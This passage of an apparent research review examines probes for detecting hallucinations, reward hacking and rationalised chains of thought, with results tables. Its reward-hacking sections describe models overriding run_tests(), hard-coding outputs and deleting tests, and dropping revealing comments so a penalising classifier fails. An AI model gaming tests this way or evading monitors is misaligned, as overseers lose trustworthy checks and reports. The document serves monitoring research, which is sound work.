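| Planted | Natural | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Natural | Planted | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Planted | Planted | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

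Probes trained and tested on planted errors score highest, but those scores are weak evidence of how well the probes work in real use. On natural restaurant descriptions, the probe trained on planted errors scores 0.71, the same as random guessing.

Half of the responses in the planted test sets contain an error, so flagging every response would give an F1 of 0.67. The probe scores only 0.17 on news summaries because it flags almost nothing. At that score, it would be catching about 10% of the errors if its flags were no better than chance, and about 9% if every flag were correct. The planted news errors come from an existing dataset whose creators edited human-written summaries, while the natural errors come from Llama-2-13B. The probe may have learned to recognise the kind of text in which Llama-2 makes mistakes, which differs from human-written summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest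 that differences between the two sets of annotation instructions may also have contributed to the low score.

Probes transferred unevenly between the three tasks. On restaurant descriptions, a probe trained on news summaries had an F1 of 0.06, and one trained on dialogue had 0.71, which is the same as guessing. But on news summaries, probes trained on either of the other tasks reached 0.65 to 0.67, compared with 0.70 for a probe trained on news. CH-Wang and colleagues conclude that each probe may be overfitting to its own dataset, and that a consistent signal of hallucination may not exist.

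### Transfer to other kinds of text

Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, reached a similar conclusion about detectors that judge whole responses. They started with RAGTruth, whose responses come from three tasks: question answering, summarisation and turning structured data into text. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its data-to-text responses, 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A detector can therefore do well on the combined dataset by recognising the task.

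A rule that flagged every data-to-text response as hallucinated, and no other responses, had an AUC of 0.71. SAPLMA, a small neural network applied to hidden states, had 0.70, and ReDeEP, a more elaborate detector that measures how much the model relies on its source, had 0.73 to 0.75. The data-to-text prompts contain JSON, a format for structured data, and a linear probe could recognise them perfectly from a single hidden state. Within single tasks, the AUC of one version of ReDeEP ranged from 0.40 to 0.64.

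Dubanowska and colleagues then trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. The AUCs were close to chance, at 0.51 for logistic regression, 0.52 for ReDeEP and 0.55 for SAPLMA. Training on one RAGTruth task and testing on another gave similar results.

These numbers probably make the detectors look slightly worse than they are, for two reasons. First, the reported AUC for logistic regression nearly always matches the average recall of the two classes, which is what AUC becomes when it is computed from yes-or-no verdicts instead of scores. A probe whose scores had all shifted past the threshold would then get 0.5, even if it still ranked the responses well. SAPLMA's AUCs don't follow this pattern, and it also transferred poorly, so the failure to transfer is not just an artefact of how the AUC was computed. Second, the logistic regression probes in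 the cross-task test had little signal to transfer, averaging 0.58 on the task they were trained on and 0.52 on the other two.

A better probe detects more hallucinations on the same benchmark. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) averaged the hidden states of each RAGTruth response at a middle layer and fitted a logistic regression to all 15,090 training responses. Their best version has an AUC of 0.88 on data-to-text, 0.86 on questions and 0.84 on summaries. Each AUC is calculated within a single task, so the probe can't achieve it by recognising the task. With scikit-learn's default regularisation and all the dimensions, their probes had AUCs of only 0.79 to 0.85 on the combined test set. Constraining the probes by reducing the hidden states to 512 dimensions raised this to 0.88–0.89, and stronger regularisation worked equally well.

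Their probes also transferred better, though unevenly. Without further training, they reached 0.84 to 0.94 on questions from another dataset, HaluEval, but only 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries.

Obeso and colleagues report much better transfer. Their linear probes do as well on HealthBench as on LongFact, and reach AUCs of about 0.85 on MATH. But HealthBench is a fairly mild test because, although the topic is new, the responses are factual answers by the same model, and the same annotator marked the same kinds of entity. Dubanowska and colleagues, by contrast, changed the task, the source of the labels and the format of the prompts.

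MATH is a bigger change from the training setup, because the probe never trained on mathematics and the label is whether the final answer is correct. But uncertainty measures also do well on it without any training. The linear probe may be detecting that a problem is hard for the model, or just that a solution is long. A length baseline would show whether solution length explains the result.

The labels may also explain part of the difference between the studies. A long response contains both true and fabricated entities, and a feature that is constant throughout the response, such as JSON in the prompt, can't help rank them against each other. Such a feature can still raise the AUC somewhat, because Obeso and colleagues rank the entities of all responses together, and some prompts produce more fabrications than others. Computing the AUC separately for each response would remove this effect.

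The evidence supports using a probe on new topics within a kind of text it was trained on, but not as a general hallucination detector. The training data for Obeso and colleagues' probes covered law, medicine, science, history and biography, and this breadth may matter more than anything about the probe itself.

### What the probe reads

A natural explanation for these results is that a model's activations indicate when it is making something up, and the probe detects this. If so, a probe on a different model should do much worse, because that model did not write the text.

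A probe does only slightly worse at detecting hallucinations when the text was written by a model other than the one whose activations it reads. Obeso and colleagues trained a LoRA probe on each of their five models and tested it on text by the other four. The AUC was typically 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text. A probe on Mistral-Small-24B also did about as well when trained on Llama-3.1-8B's responses as when trained on Mistral's own. CH-Wang and colleagues' probes also worked on the hidden states of models that hadn't written the responses. Gupta and Buscaldi report that an outside model, even a smaller one, can match or beat the model that wrote the text at finding where hallucinations begin. Their models are small and old, though, and one of the three test sets contains only 57 hallucinated spans.

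Rathmayr and colleagues designed their detector around this result. Their probe uses the hidden states of an "observer", a model that processes the source, the question and the finished response but generates no text. One probe therefore works for any generator, including closed models. With four different observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUC on RAGTruth was 0.879 to 0.894. When they left one of the six generators out of training, performance on that generator's responses hardly changed, and they estimated that the drop was likely no more than about 0.02. They didn't train a probe on the generators' own hidden states, so the experiment can't show how much performance, if any, is lost by using an observer instead.

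An observer's success on RAGTruth isn't very surprising, because the observer can read the source. Any competent reader can notice that a summary mentions a number that isn't in the article. LettuceDetect, a text classifier with 396 million parameters trained on the same annotations, has an AUC of 0.864, only 0.03 below the best observer probe.

Detecting false claims about the world is harder to explain this way, since the reader has no source to compare them with. The probe may be judging how plausible the text is. Page numbers in a citation to an obscure paper, for example, are often wrong, whoever writes them. A probe can learn this from any model that represents "obscure paper" and "page number". It would then flag kinds of statement that are often wrong, without any information about whether the generator knew the particular fact.

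The observer's own knowledge can also help detect errors. If it has learned that Curie was born in 1867, its hidden state at "71" may reflect the conflict with that date, regardless of who wrote the sentence. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models did better whichever model wrote the text, and that every probe did worse on text by larger models. They suggest that a small observer lacks the knowledge to verify some of what a large model gets right. But the LoRA matrices are also bigger in larger models, which could partly explain why probes on those models did better.

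The generator has no special record of having written the text. Its hidden states depend only on the words and its weights, so rereading its answer reproduces them, apart from rounding errors. Its one possible advantage over another model is its weights, because they determine which facts it can recall, and the other model may be able to recall different ones.

The small losses in performance across models suggest that the probes mostly use information that any similar model could supply, such as how plausible the text is. But they don't prove it, because language models tend to learn and miss the same facts. If neither Llama nor Gemma has learned a minor chemist's birthday, a probe that detects this gap from Gemma's activations will also predict Llama's mistakes.

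In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B would each answer a question correctly. Each probe read one hidden state at the end of the question, either from the model that would answer or from one of the other two. Across all questions, probes on another model did about as well in most cases as probes on the answering model. But any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, and the researchers designed their experiment to remove this overlap.

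Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same trained probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, each model's own probe now did better in all nine comparisons, by about 5%. The advantage grew with depth in the network, which fits the idea that the model looks up facts as it processes the question. In mathematics there was still no advantage.

A little of the information about factual errors seems to be private to the generator. These probes use only the question, before the model has written anything. A pointwise probe also uses the answer, which gives an observer more evidence, so the generator's advantage could be smaller. It could also be larger, because the details in a long answer are more obscure than trivia and two models may have learned different ones.

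*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tests whether hidden states can predict that an answer to a logic question will be wrong before the model has stated it. The hidden states over the prompt and first 48 tokens gave an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a simple word-count classifier on the same text. Only 45 of the 412 answers in this test were wrong, so the figures are rough. Across questions, the hidden states didn't beat every method that reads the visible text, but a signal remained when comparing two answers to the same question, which the question's difficulty can't explain.

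*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured how much hidden states add to a detector that already uses information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states raised the AUC by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model. On a task where the model had to name real database identifiers, the gain was less than 0.005. For the Qwen model, the identifier it wrote was enough on its own for an AUC of 0.98. A probe tested alone on that task would look excellent, even though it would add almost nothing to the information in the text.

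*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) gives the clearest example of a hidden state containing the right answer when the model's output is wrong. On a task with about 50 candidate answers, a linear probe on the last layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of the trials where the model had written a wrong one, 37 times the chance rate. This result doesn't show that hallucination probes rely on such information, or that an observer reading the same prompt would lack it.

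Researchers could directly test whether a probe tracks what the model has learned or only how plausible the text is by keeping the text fixed and changing what the model has learned. They could invent a chemist, train one copy of a model on documents that give her birth year as 1867, and train another copy on documents that give 1871. They would then run the probe on both copies as they process the sentence "She was born in 1871". The sentence is equally plausible in both cases, so a probe that tracks plausibility would give it about the same score. A probe that tracks what the model has learned would give it a high score only in the copy trained on 1867. The probe should be trained beforehand on ordinary facts, and the researchers would have to check that training the copies hadn't shifted the probe's scores in general.

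A less demanding experiment would apply Ashuach and colleagues' method to long answers. Researchers could ask two models directly about each entity, keep the entities that only one model gets right, and compare probes on both models.

A probe that measures plausibility is still useful for monitoring. It can also be used on closed models by having a separate observer model read their output, which requires an extra forward pass. But it is weak at catching plausible errors. If a model writes that Marie Curie was "born in Warsaw in 1871", the phrase is of a kind that is usually true, and you would need to know her birth year to suspect it.

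### Stopping before a wrong answer

The SimpleQA test, in which Obeso and colleagues' system stops answering at the first flagged token, shows what the current error rates mean in use. They ran it on all five models with LoRA probes and a threshold of 0.5. They report the share of questions attempted and the accuracy on those, from which the shares of all questions follow:

| Model | Correct, no probe | Correct, with probe | Wrong, no probe | Wrong, with probe | Correct answers lost |
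|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 1.1% | 8.1% | 1.1% | 46% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2% | 9.6% | 54.9% | 9.5% | 55% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 5.5% | 2.9% | 24.0% | 4.7% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 5.4% | 2.1% | 54.4% | 7.1% | 61% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.4% | 1.3% | 75.0% | 9.9% | 71% |

The probes remove 80% to 87% of the wrong answers, but they also remove about half of the correct ones, and more than that for Gemma and Qwen. This is much better than refusing at random, which would remove the same share of both.

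Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how hard the questions are and how much harm wrong answers do. With the probe, Llama-3.3-70B loses 11.6 correct answers per 100 questions and avoids 45.4 wrong ones, so the probe is worth using if a wrong answer does more than about a quarter as much harm as a correct one does good. But SimpleQA is very hard for these models. Suppose the same model answered 90 of 100 easier questions correctly, and the probe removed the same shares of correct and wrong answers. The model would then lose 49 correct answers and avoid 8 wrong ones, so the probe would be worth using only if a wrong answer did more than about six times as much harm as a correct one does good. For most everyday questions, then, Obeso and colleagues seem right to call the approach impractical.

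Flagging the doubtful entity costs less than refusing, because the reader keeps the rest of the answer and can ignore a false alarm.

### Newer models

Four of the five models that Obeso and colleagues tested date from 2024, and the fifth, Mistral-Small-24B, came out in January 2025. Much of the research published in 2026 uses no newer models. Rathmayr and colleagues' observer models are from 2024, and the responses they judge are from 2023. Ashuach and colleagues' three main models are also from 2024, although the overall pattern was the same with the newer Qwen-3-32B. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) uses stronger models such as GPT-5 to label its evaluation data, which may reduce labeling errors but doesn't show how well a probe works on the hidden states of a current frontier model.

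Results on older models could be too optimistic, because more accurate models make fewer errors and those errors may be harder to spot. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo hallucinated in only about 10% of their responses. The best observer probe's AUC was 0.81 to 0.82 on these two models' responses, compared with 0.84 to 0.92 for the four weaker generators. At the default threshold of 0.5, its F1 was 0.40, compared with 0.76 on the whole test set. A new threshold would recover some of the lost F1 but wouldn't change the AUC.

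## Detecting reward hacking

Reward hacking has no natural unit to label, unlike a fabricated date, which takes up a few tokens that annotators can usually roughly agree on. In *Steering RL Training* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to solve programming problems and told it that a function called run_tests() would check its code. They deliberately left a loophole that let the model replace the real tests by defining run_tests() itself.

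Some of the resulting hacks are easy to mark. If the model's function contains only "pass", which does nothing in Python, an annotator can mark that word or the whole function. Other versions printed the results without checking them, so the fault is a missing line. Others contained incorrect test cases that matched the model's incorrect solution. These test cases look ordinary, so an annotator has to compare each one with the problem to see that it is wrong.

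The researchers counted a response as reward hacking only if its solution failed the real tests. If the solution was correct, the same run_tests() counted only as an attempt, so identical tokens could be labeled positive or negative depending on code elsewhere in the response.

A hack can also start in the model's chain of thought, before any code. If the model plans there to print the expected outputs and then prints them, an annotator could mark the plan, the code or both. In prose, a model may stuff an answer with keywords that the grader rewards. The hack is then a pattern across the whole answer, since each keyword is harmless on its own.

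None of the studies below uses span labels. They label the model, the response or an agent's next action instead.

### Labels that identify the model

Wilhelm and colleagues avoided annotating their training text by creating one model that hacks and one that doesn't. They trained two LoRA adapters each for Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B. The hack adapter learned from School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of answers that exploit the way they are graded on otherwise harmless tasks. The control adapter learned from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset. They then built the monitor as follows:

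1. Record the hidden state of every generated token at each of the last four layers.
2. Convert each hidden state into features with a sparse autoencoder.
3. Standardise the features and compress them with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.
4. At each layer, train a logistic regression to predict which adapter produced the token.
5. Average the token probabilities over the chain of thought, or over the answer if there is none. Then average over the four layers and flag the response if the result is at least 0.5.

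A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe each hidden state using a few features from a long list. In its usual form, it computes features z from a hidden state h and then tries to reconstruct h from them:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e), ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Training the autoencoder minimises |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ_j |z_j|. The first term penalises the difference between the hidden state h and its reconstruction ĥ, and the second pushes most of the features z_j to zero. Researchers use these features because they often correspond to recognisable concepts, which single dimensions of a hidden state rarely do. Wilhelm and colleagues' autoencoders have 8,000 features, about twice the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states.

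Standardising and PCA are both linear, so the classifier is still a linear probe on the autoencoder features. Wilhelm and colleagues don't compare it with a probe on the raw hidden states, so it is unclear whether the autoencoder improves detection.

In training, every token from the hack adapter gets the label 1, even in answers that solve the task without hacking. These labels are even coarser than labels copied from a judgement of the whole response, because nobody has checked whether each response contains a hack.

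The larger problem is that the classifier may learn to detect fine-tuning instead of reward hacking. A LoRA adapter changes the computation at every token, so the word "the" generally has different hidden states under the two adapters, even in identical text. The training datasets probably also differ in topic, style and format. A classifier could separate the adapters almost perfectly using any of these differences.

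Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on adapters that had not been used to train it. These adapters were trained on mixtures containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking data. The average score rose with the share of hacking data, although it levelled off for Qwen. But the other traces of the hacking dataset would presumably become stronger too, so this result fits both explanations.

They also compared the monitor's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgements of the answers:

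| Hacking data in training | Falcon F1 | Llama F1 | Qwen F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.897 |
| 10% | 0.868 | 0.837 | 0.862 |
| 50% | 0.903 | 0.946 | 0.868 |
| 90% | 0.868 | 0.941 | 0.862 |
| 100% (hack) | 0.903 | 0.961 | 0.784 |

These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how many answers GPT-4o judged to be hacks. If it judged 85% of the hack adapter's answers to be hacks, a monitor that flagged every answer would have an F1 of 0.92. The control adapter's perfect scores are also odd. If that adapter never hacks and the monitor never flags its answers, the F1 for detecting hacks is undefined, so the table must use some other convention. In three cases, two scores for the same model are identical to three decimals, which would be a surprising coincidence unless the test set is small.

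A more informative test would compute the AUC within a single mixed adapter, comparing the answers in which it hacked with those in which it didn't, so that traces of fine-tuning would be present in both groups. Another control would be an adapter trained on honest answers to the School of Reward Hacks prompts. If the monitor gave it high scores too, it would be detecting the dataset's topics or format.

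The same doubt applies to the timing results. Wilhelm and colleagues asked the models for chains of thought of about 64 to 512 tokens and averaged the scores in blocks of 64 tokens. Llama's scores started high and fell, while Qwen's rose towards the end. Falcon's rose late for the adapters trained on 5% and 10% hacking data and were more even for those trained on more. These patterns held across chain lengths.

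Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that monitors can often detect reward hacking well before the final answer. But without token labels, nobody can check whether a monitor's high scores coincide with a plan to hack. The scores could follow the same curve if fine-tuning mainly changed how Llama begins its reasoning.

### The same monitor in agents

Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, applied this monitor to agents, which repeatedly observe a situation, reason about it and choose an action. Their main environment was a modified version of ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. They added actions that let the agent cheat, such as choosing an easy grader or claiming to have finished. The results for Qwen were:

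| Hacking data in training | Average monitor score | Reported exploit rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (control) | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| 100% (hack) | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The hack adapter has the highest average score but rarely exploits the environment, while the 10% adapter scores lower than the control and exploits the environment far more often. The reported rates seem to count each exploit twice, because they are the sum of two categories with identical values. Halving them gives a total of 184 exploits, the number Wilhelm and Kao use in their prediction experiment. If so, the true rate for the 50% adapter would be about 22.5%, but the comparison between adapters stays the same.

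Wilhelm and Kao interpret a high score as a latent tendency to hack that leads to an exploit only in the right circumstances. This makes sense in general, since an agent can't choose an easy grader where none is offered. But all five adapters acted in the same environment, so the available actions don't readily explain why the hack adapter exploited it so much less than the 50% adapter. Falcon's results are even harder to explain this way. Its control adapter scored 0.075 on average and had a reported exploit rate of 4.3%, while its hack adapter scored 0.999 and never exploited the environment. The monitor may just be measuring how closely an adapter resembles the hack adapter from its training data.

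Wilhelm and Kao also trained a logistic regression to predict the agent's next action. Its inputs included summaries of the monitor's scores, the model's uncertainty about its next token, and context such as the step number and the previous action. Adding the other inputs to the monitor's scores helped predict "bad" actions, a broad category that includes invalid moves, raising the AUC from 0.57 to 0.67. It did not clearly help predict reward hacking, since the AUC for exploits was 0.77 with the monitor alone and 0.76 with all the inputs.

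The 0.77 figure also combines all five adapters. About 137 of the 184 exploits came from the 50% adapter, so a predictor based only on whether that adapter was running would have an AUC of about 0.84. Within the 50% adapter, Wilhelm and Kao's best setting reached a more encouraging 0.83, but that result covers only 39 exploits and is the best of several combinations of inputs and reasoning lengths.

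### Labels for what the model did

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, also point out that Wilhelm and colleagues' labels identify the model variant, and instead label what a single model did on each attempt. Qwen3-8B had up to three turns to solve each programming problem and saw test feedback between turns. In one environment it could edit the tests, and in the other it could change only its solution. GPT-5.4 judged most finished attempts for test tampering, hard-coded outputs, special treatment of visible inputs and other ways around the evaluation. Most attempts that failed without changing the editable tests automatically received a negative label. The dataset has 173,561 attempts, and a human audit of 305 agreed with 97% of the labels.

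Since all the attempts come from the same model, a probe can't score well by detecting a particular adapter. Jiang and colleagues also compute the AUC separately for each problem and then average the results, so a probe can't raise its score by detecting problems where cheating is more likely.

Their labels count a shortcut as positive even if it fails, as when the model deletes one failing test but another still fails. If only successful cheating counted as positive, this attempt would be labeled negative. In the editable-test environment, a version of their top-eight probe trained that way ranked shortcut attempts with an AUC of 0.65, compared with 0.98 when all attempts counted as positive. A set of simpler probes fell from 0.96 to 0.30, so they usually ranked cheating below honest work.

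The main probe gives each token a score from its hidden states at layers 18 and 24, then averages the eight highest:

u_i = w · LN([h_18,i ; h_24,i]) + b, score = average of the eight largest u_i

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the combined vector. The token scorer is pointwise, but it learns from one label per attempt. Because the loss depends only on the eight highest scores, it doesn't push up the score of every neutral token in a cheating attempt, whereas copying the attempt's label to each token would. Jiang and colleagues don't report whether the eight tokens lie in the shortcut.

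They compared this rule with several others. The last column shows results for probes trained only on cases where the model could edit the tests, so mostly on test tampering. These probes were then tested on cases where the model could cheat only in its own solution.

| How the probe combines tokens | Editable tests | Read-only tests | Trained on editable, tested on read-only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight highest scores | 0.981 | 0.997 | 0.959 |
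| Highest 32-token average | 0.976 | 0.997 | 0.770 |
| Average with learned weights | 0.974 | 0.997 | 0.671 |
| Average over all tokens | 0.961 | 0.997 | 0.785 |
| Last token | 0.958 | 0.995 | 0.592 |

The choice of rule hardly matters when the training data include both kinds of cheating. But when the test uses a kind of cheating missing from the training data, the top-eight average performs far better than the other rules. Jiang and colleagues repeated the main comparison with several random seeds for two of the rules, but they report no repeats for this transfer test, so the exact gaps may not be reliable.

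They also ran the top-eight probe on unfinished final turns:

| Share of the final turn completed | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, editable tests | 0.887 | 0.896 | 0.940 | 0.950 | 0.975 | 0.981 |
| AUC, read-only tests | 0.623 | 0.716 | 0.873 | 0.946 | 0.995 | 0.997 |

The probe can therefore give a useful score before the model finishes writing. But the context also includes earlier turns, and the 10% point of the final turn is, on average, about halfway through the whole attempt. Jiang and colleagues didn't mark where each shortcut starts, so a high score at 50% may come before or after the shortcut.

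This is also an unusual form of reward hacking because the prompts included instructions to pass the tests "by any means necessary", and the read-only version explicitly allowed hard-coded answers. Without this permission, the model still cheated in 19.5% of attempts with editable tests, but its cheating rate with read-only tests fell from about 22% to 0.9%. The probe's AUC remained 0.98 in both cases, although the read-only figure is based on only 37 shortcuts.

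### When reading the output is enough

A high AUC doesn't show that a monitor needs hidden states. Jiang and colleagues tested several detectors that use only the text of the finished files. The strongest was a logistic regression on 22 simple features, such as whether the model removed test cases and whether expected outputs appear word for word in its solution.

| Detector | All | Editable tests | Read-only tests | Added time |
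|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 0.953 | 0.946 | 0.967 | 0.75 ms |
| Qwen3-8B, asked about shortcuts | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 | 35.7 ms |
| 22 features of the files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 | 1.2 ms |
| Top-eight probe | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 | 3.2 ms |
| Self-report probe | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.998 | 30.8 ms |
| Several probes plus the 22 features | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 8.4 ms |

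The self-report probe needs another pass through the model. The input is the finished files, followed by a question about whether the model responded truthfully and the fixed answer "Yes". The probe reads the hidden state at the end of this input.

Overall, the top-eight probe and the 22 features perform about equally well. The features have some advantage because GPT-5.4 was given a similar comparison of the test files when it assigned the labels. On a second model, Llama-3.1-8B, the features reached 0.995 and the probe 0.920. A single yes-or-no check for whether the test file had changed also beat the probe on that model, reaching 0.942.

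The probe looks more useful at a fixed threshold. With Qwen3-8B and a 1% false positive rate, it caught 92% of shortcuts, the features caught 75%, and the two combined caught 99%. The probe and the features make somewhat different mistakes and both take little compute, so there is little reason to use only one.

The probe may also rely on the same evidence as the text checks. In the read-only test set, 93% of cheating solutions have a comment that mentions the shortcut. Still, Jiang and colleagues' probe with learned weights had an AUC of 0.98 on a separate set of solutions without words such as "hardcode" or "test case", so it doesn't depend only on explicit admissions.

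One small experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic with a faulty grader that accepted a particular wrong answer, which the prompt included as a hint. The model soon stopped calculating and copied the hint. A linear probe separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUC of 0.998, but checking whether the answer matched the hint classified every answer correctly. Before the model began its answer, the probe's AUC was only 0.565, so it gave almost no early warning.

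The author then changed the grader to require several lines of working, hoping that the model would learn to disguise the copied answer. Instead, the model learned to calculate the answer. The experiment used one very small model, with one training run per setting, and a more capable model might well have learned to disguise the copying. But the result shows why near-perfect detection of an obvious hack is weak evidence that a probe can find hidden ones.

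A probe could still help when a check that takes little compute can't catch the hack from the output. The task may have no correct answer to compare with, as when another model grades an essay. The hack may take a form that whoever wrote the check didn't foresee, or the monitor may have to act before the model finishes the file.

If annotators can't recognise a hack in the finished response, they can't label examples of it to train a probe. Researchers would have to train on hacks they can verify, for instance by planting loopholes, and hope that the probe transfers to the hacks annotators miss. The top-eight probe's transfer from test tampering to hard-coding is promising, but both of those hacks are visible in the code.

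### Probes as monitors during training

*Steering RL Training* compared several monitors as safeguards against a model learning to hack. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. After reinforcement learning with the run_tests() loophole, it hacked in about 79% of test responses. The researchers then repeated the training with a monitor, and either subtracted a penalty from the reward for flagged responses or excluded those responses from training. They ran each setup three times.

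The probe was a logistic regression on layer 34, with an AUC of 0.99 on held-out data. The researchers collected hacked responses from models that had already learned to hack, then trained the probe on the original model's hidden states for that text. This avoids the adapter traces that were a problem in Wilhelm and colleagues' hidden states, but it doesn't remove differences in writing style. The researchers also varied the function's name so that the probe couldn't rely on the string "run_tests".

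| Monitor | Accuracy during training | Used as a penalty | Used for screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check against the real tests | 100% | About 0% hacking | 0.9% hacking |
| Linear probe | About 80% with the penalty | 0% hacking | 1 of 3 runs learned to hack |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | About 50% | No run above 20% hacking | 2 of 3 runs learned to hack |

The probe did better than the language-model judge and harmed coding performance less. The comparison is somewhat unfair to judges in general, because the researchers used a cheap model without reasoning. They expect a more expensive judge to be more accurate.

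As a penalty, the probe worked better than an exact check with 10% of its verdicts flipped at random. With the altered check, the model learned to hack in one of three runs, and the average hacking rate was 15%. The researchers suggest that the probe may detect precursors of hacking. The difference could also arise because the two monitors make different kinds of errors.

In their setup, a response earned 3.0 for passing and 0.5 for correct formatting, and lost 3.0 if the monitor flagged it. A caught hack earned 0.5, the same as an honest wrong answer, while a missed one earned 3.5. If the monitor misses 10% of hacks, a hack earns 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8 on average, still more than an honest wrong answer. Raising the penalty to 4.0 would lower this average to −0.1. False alarms don't add to the reward for hacking, so a probe whose errors were mostly false alarms could prevent hacking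 better than a more accurate monitor that misses more hacks. With only three runs per setup, chance is also a plausible explanation.

Jiang and colleagues found that strong penalties from their probes also reduced cheating, from 82–91% of passing solutions to 1–5%. A penalty from a word-frequency classifier worked at first, but the model then largely stopped writing revealing comments, and the classifier's AUC on passing solutions fell from 0.96 to 0.14. Training against a probe can also weaken it, because the model may learn to hack in ways that the probe scores low.

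Both studies used GRPO, a training method that compares several responses to the same problem and gives each one a single reward. A false alarm therefore penalises all the code in a response, including the correct parts. *Steering RL Training* proposes token-level detectors that could direct the penalty at the hack, but warns that they are hard to design for realistic cases. Training one on span labels would require deciding which tokens in a program count as the hack.

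## Detecting rationalisation in chains of thought

Annotators labelling a reward hack can at least argue about which lines of the program to mark, but a rationalised chain of thought may contain no faulty line. Suppose a model answers A to a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when the prompt also includes the claim that an expert chose B. Its chain of thought gives reasons for B and leaves out the expert. Each sentence may be reasonable, and a model that would have chosen B without the claim could have written the same text.

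*Catching rationalization in the act* therefore defines the behaviour by comparing runs. The model answers each question once without a hint, then once for each option with a hint pointing to that option. If h is the hinted option, nearly all responses fall into three groups:

| Label | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Motivated | Not h | h |
| Aligned | h | h |
| Resistant | Not h | Same as without the hint |

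A motivated response counts as rationalisation if its reasoning doesn't mention the hint. The label depends on what the model would have answered without the hint, so it applies to the whole trace, and nobody marks any particular token as rationalisation. Copying the label to every token would create the usual problems of inherited labels.

Any edit to a prompt can change a model's answer when the decision is close, so some cases counted as motivated could be due to chance. But if the switches were random, a model that first answered A and then saw a hint for B would switch to C or D about twice as often as to B. The researchers found that switches to unhinted options were uncommon, so the hint probably caused most of the motivated answers.

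### Probes before and after the reasoning

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B on four sets of questions, covering academic subjects, algebra, science and common sense. They used three kinds of hint:

- A sycophancy hint states that an expert indicates a particular answer.
- A consistency hint puts the answer in an earlier reply, as if the model had already given it, and asks for an explanation.
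- A metadata hint puts the answer in an XML tag (a machine-readable label) named as the correct choice.

Consistency hints changed the most answers and metadata hints the fewest. The models followed hints least often on algebra questions and most often on common-sense questions, which leave more room for argument.

To remove traces that acknowledge the hint, the researchers dropped any whose reasoning contained "hint", "expert" or "metadata". A check with GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, suggested that this filter caught nearly all such traces. They didn't filter the consistency traces, so some of those may refer openly to the earlier reply.

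Their probes read a single hidden state per trace, either just before the first token of the reasoning or at its last token. They aren't linear. The main type, called a recursive feature machine, scores a new hidden state x by its similarity to the training examples x_i:

f(x) = Σ_i α_i K(x, x_i), K(x, x') = exp(−√((x − x')ᵀM(x − x')) / L)

K is 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by L. The α_i are learned weights, and the matrix M sets how much each direction in the hidden state counts towards the distance. After each fit, the method replaces M with the average of ∇f(x_i)∇f(x_i)ᵀ over the training examples, which gives more weight to directions in which the score changes most. It then fits the α_i again, for ten rounds in all.

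Before the model began reasoning, the nonlinear probes separated motivated cases from all others with AUCs of 0.65 to 0.82, depending on the model, questions and hint. Linear probes usually did worse, especially before the reasoning, but they did better for Llama after the reasoning.

The researchers also compared their probes with a text monitor, GPT-5-nano, which read the prompt, the full reasoning and the answer. They told it how the hint worked and asked how likely the model was to have answered differently without the hint. They used only motivated and aligned cases, because a resistant case is obvious from the answer. The probe that read the state before the reasoning did about as well as the monitor. The probe that read it at the end did better, by a wide margin for Qwen and Gemma and a smaller one for Llama. The researchers report these results in plots, without exact figures. GPT-5-nano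 is a weak monitor, so the comparison doesn't show that probes outperform text monitors in general.

### What the early signal could be

The model may already be set to rationalise before it writes anything. The experiment rules out two simpler explanations for the probe's success. The probe can't succeed just by detecting a hint, because every test prompt has one and the researchers trained separate probes for each kind of hint. It also can't rely on having seen the test questions in training, since the two sets of questions don't overlap.

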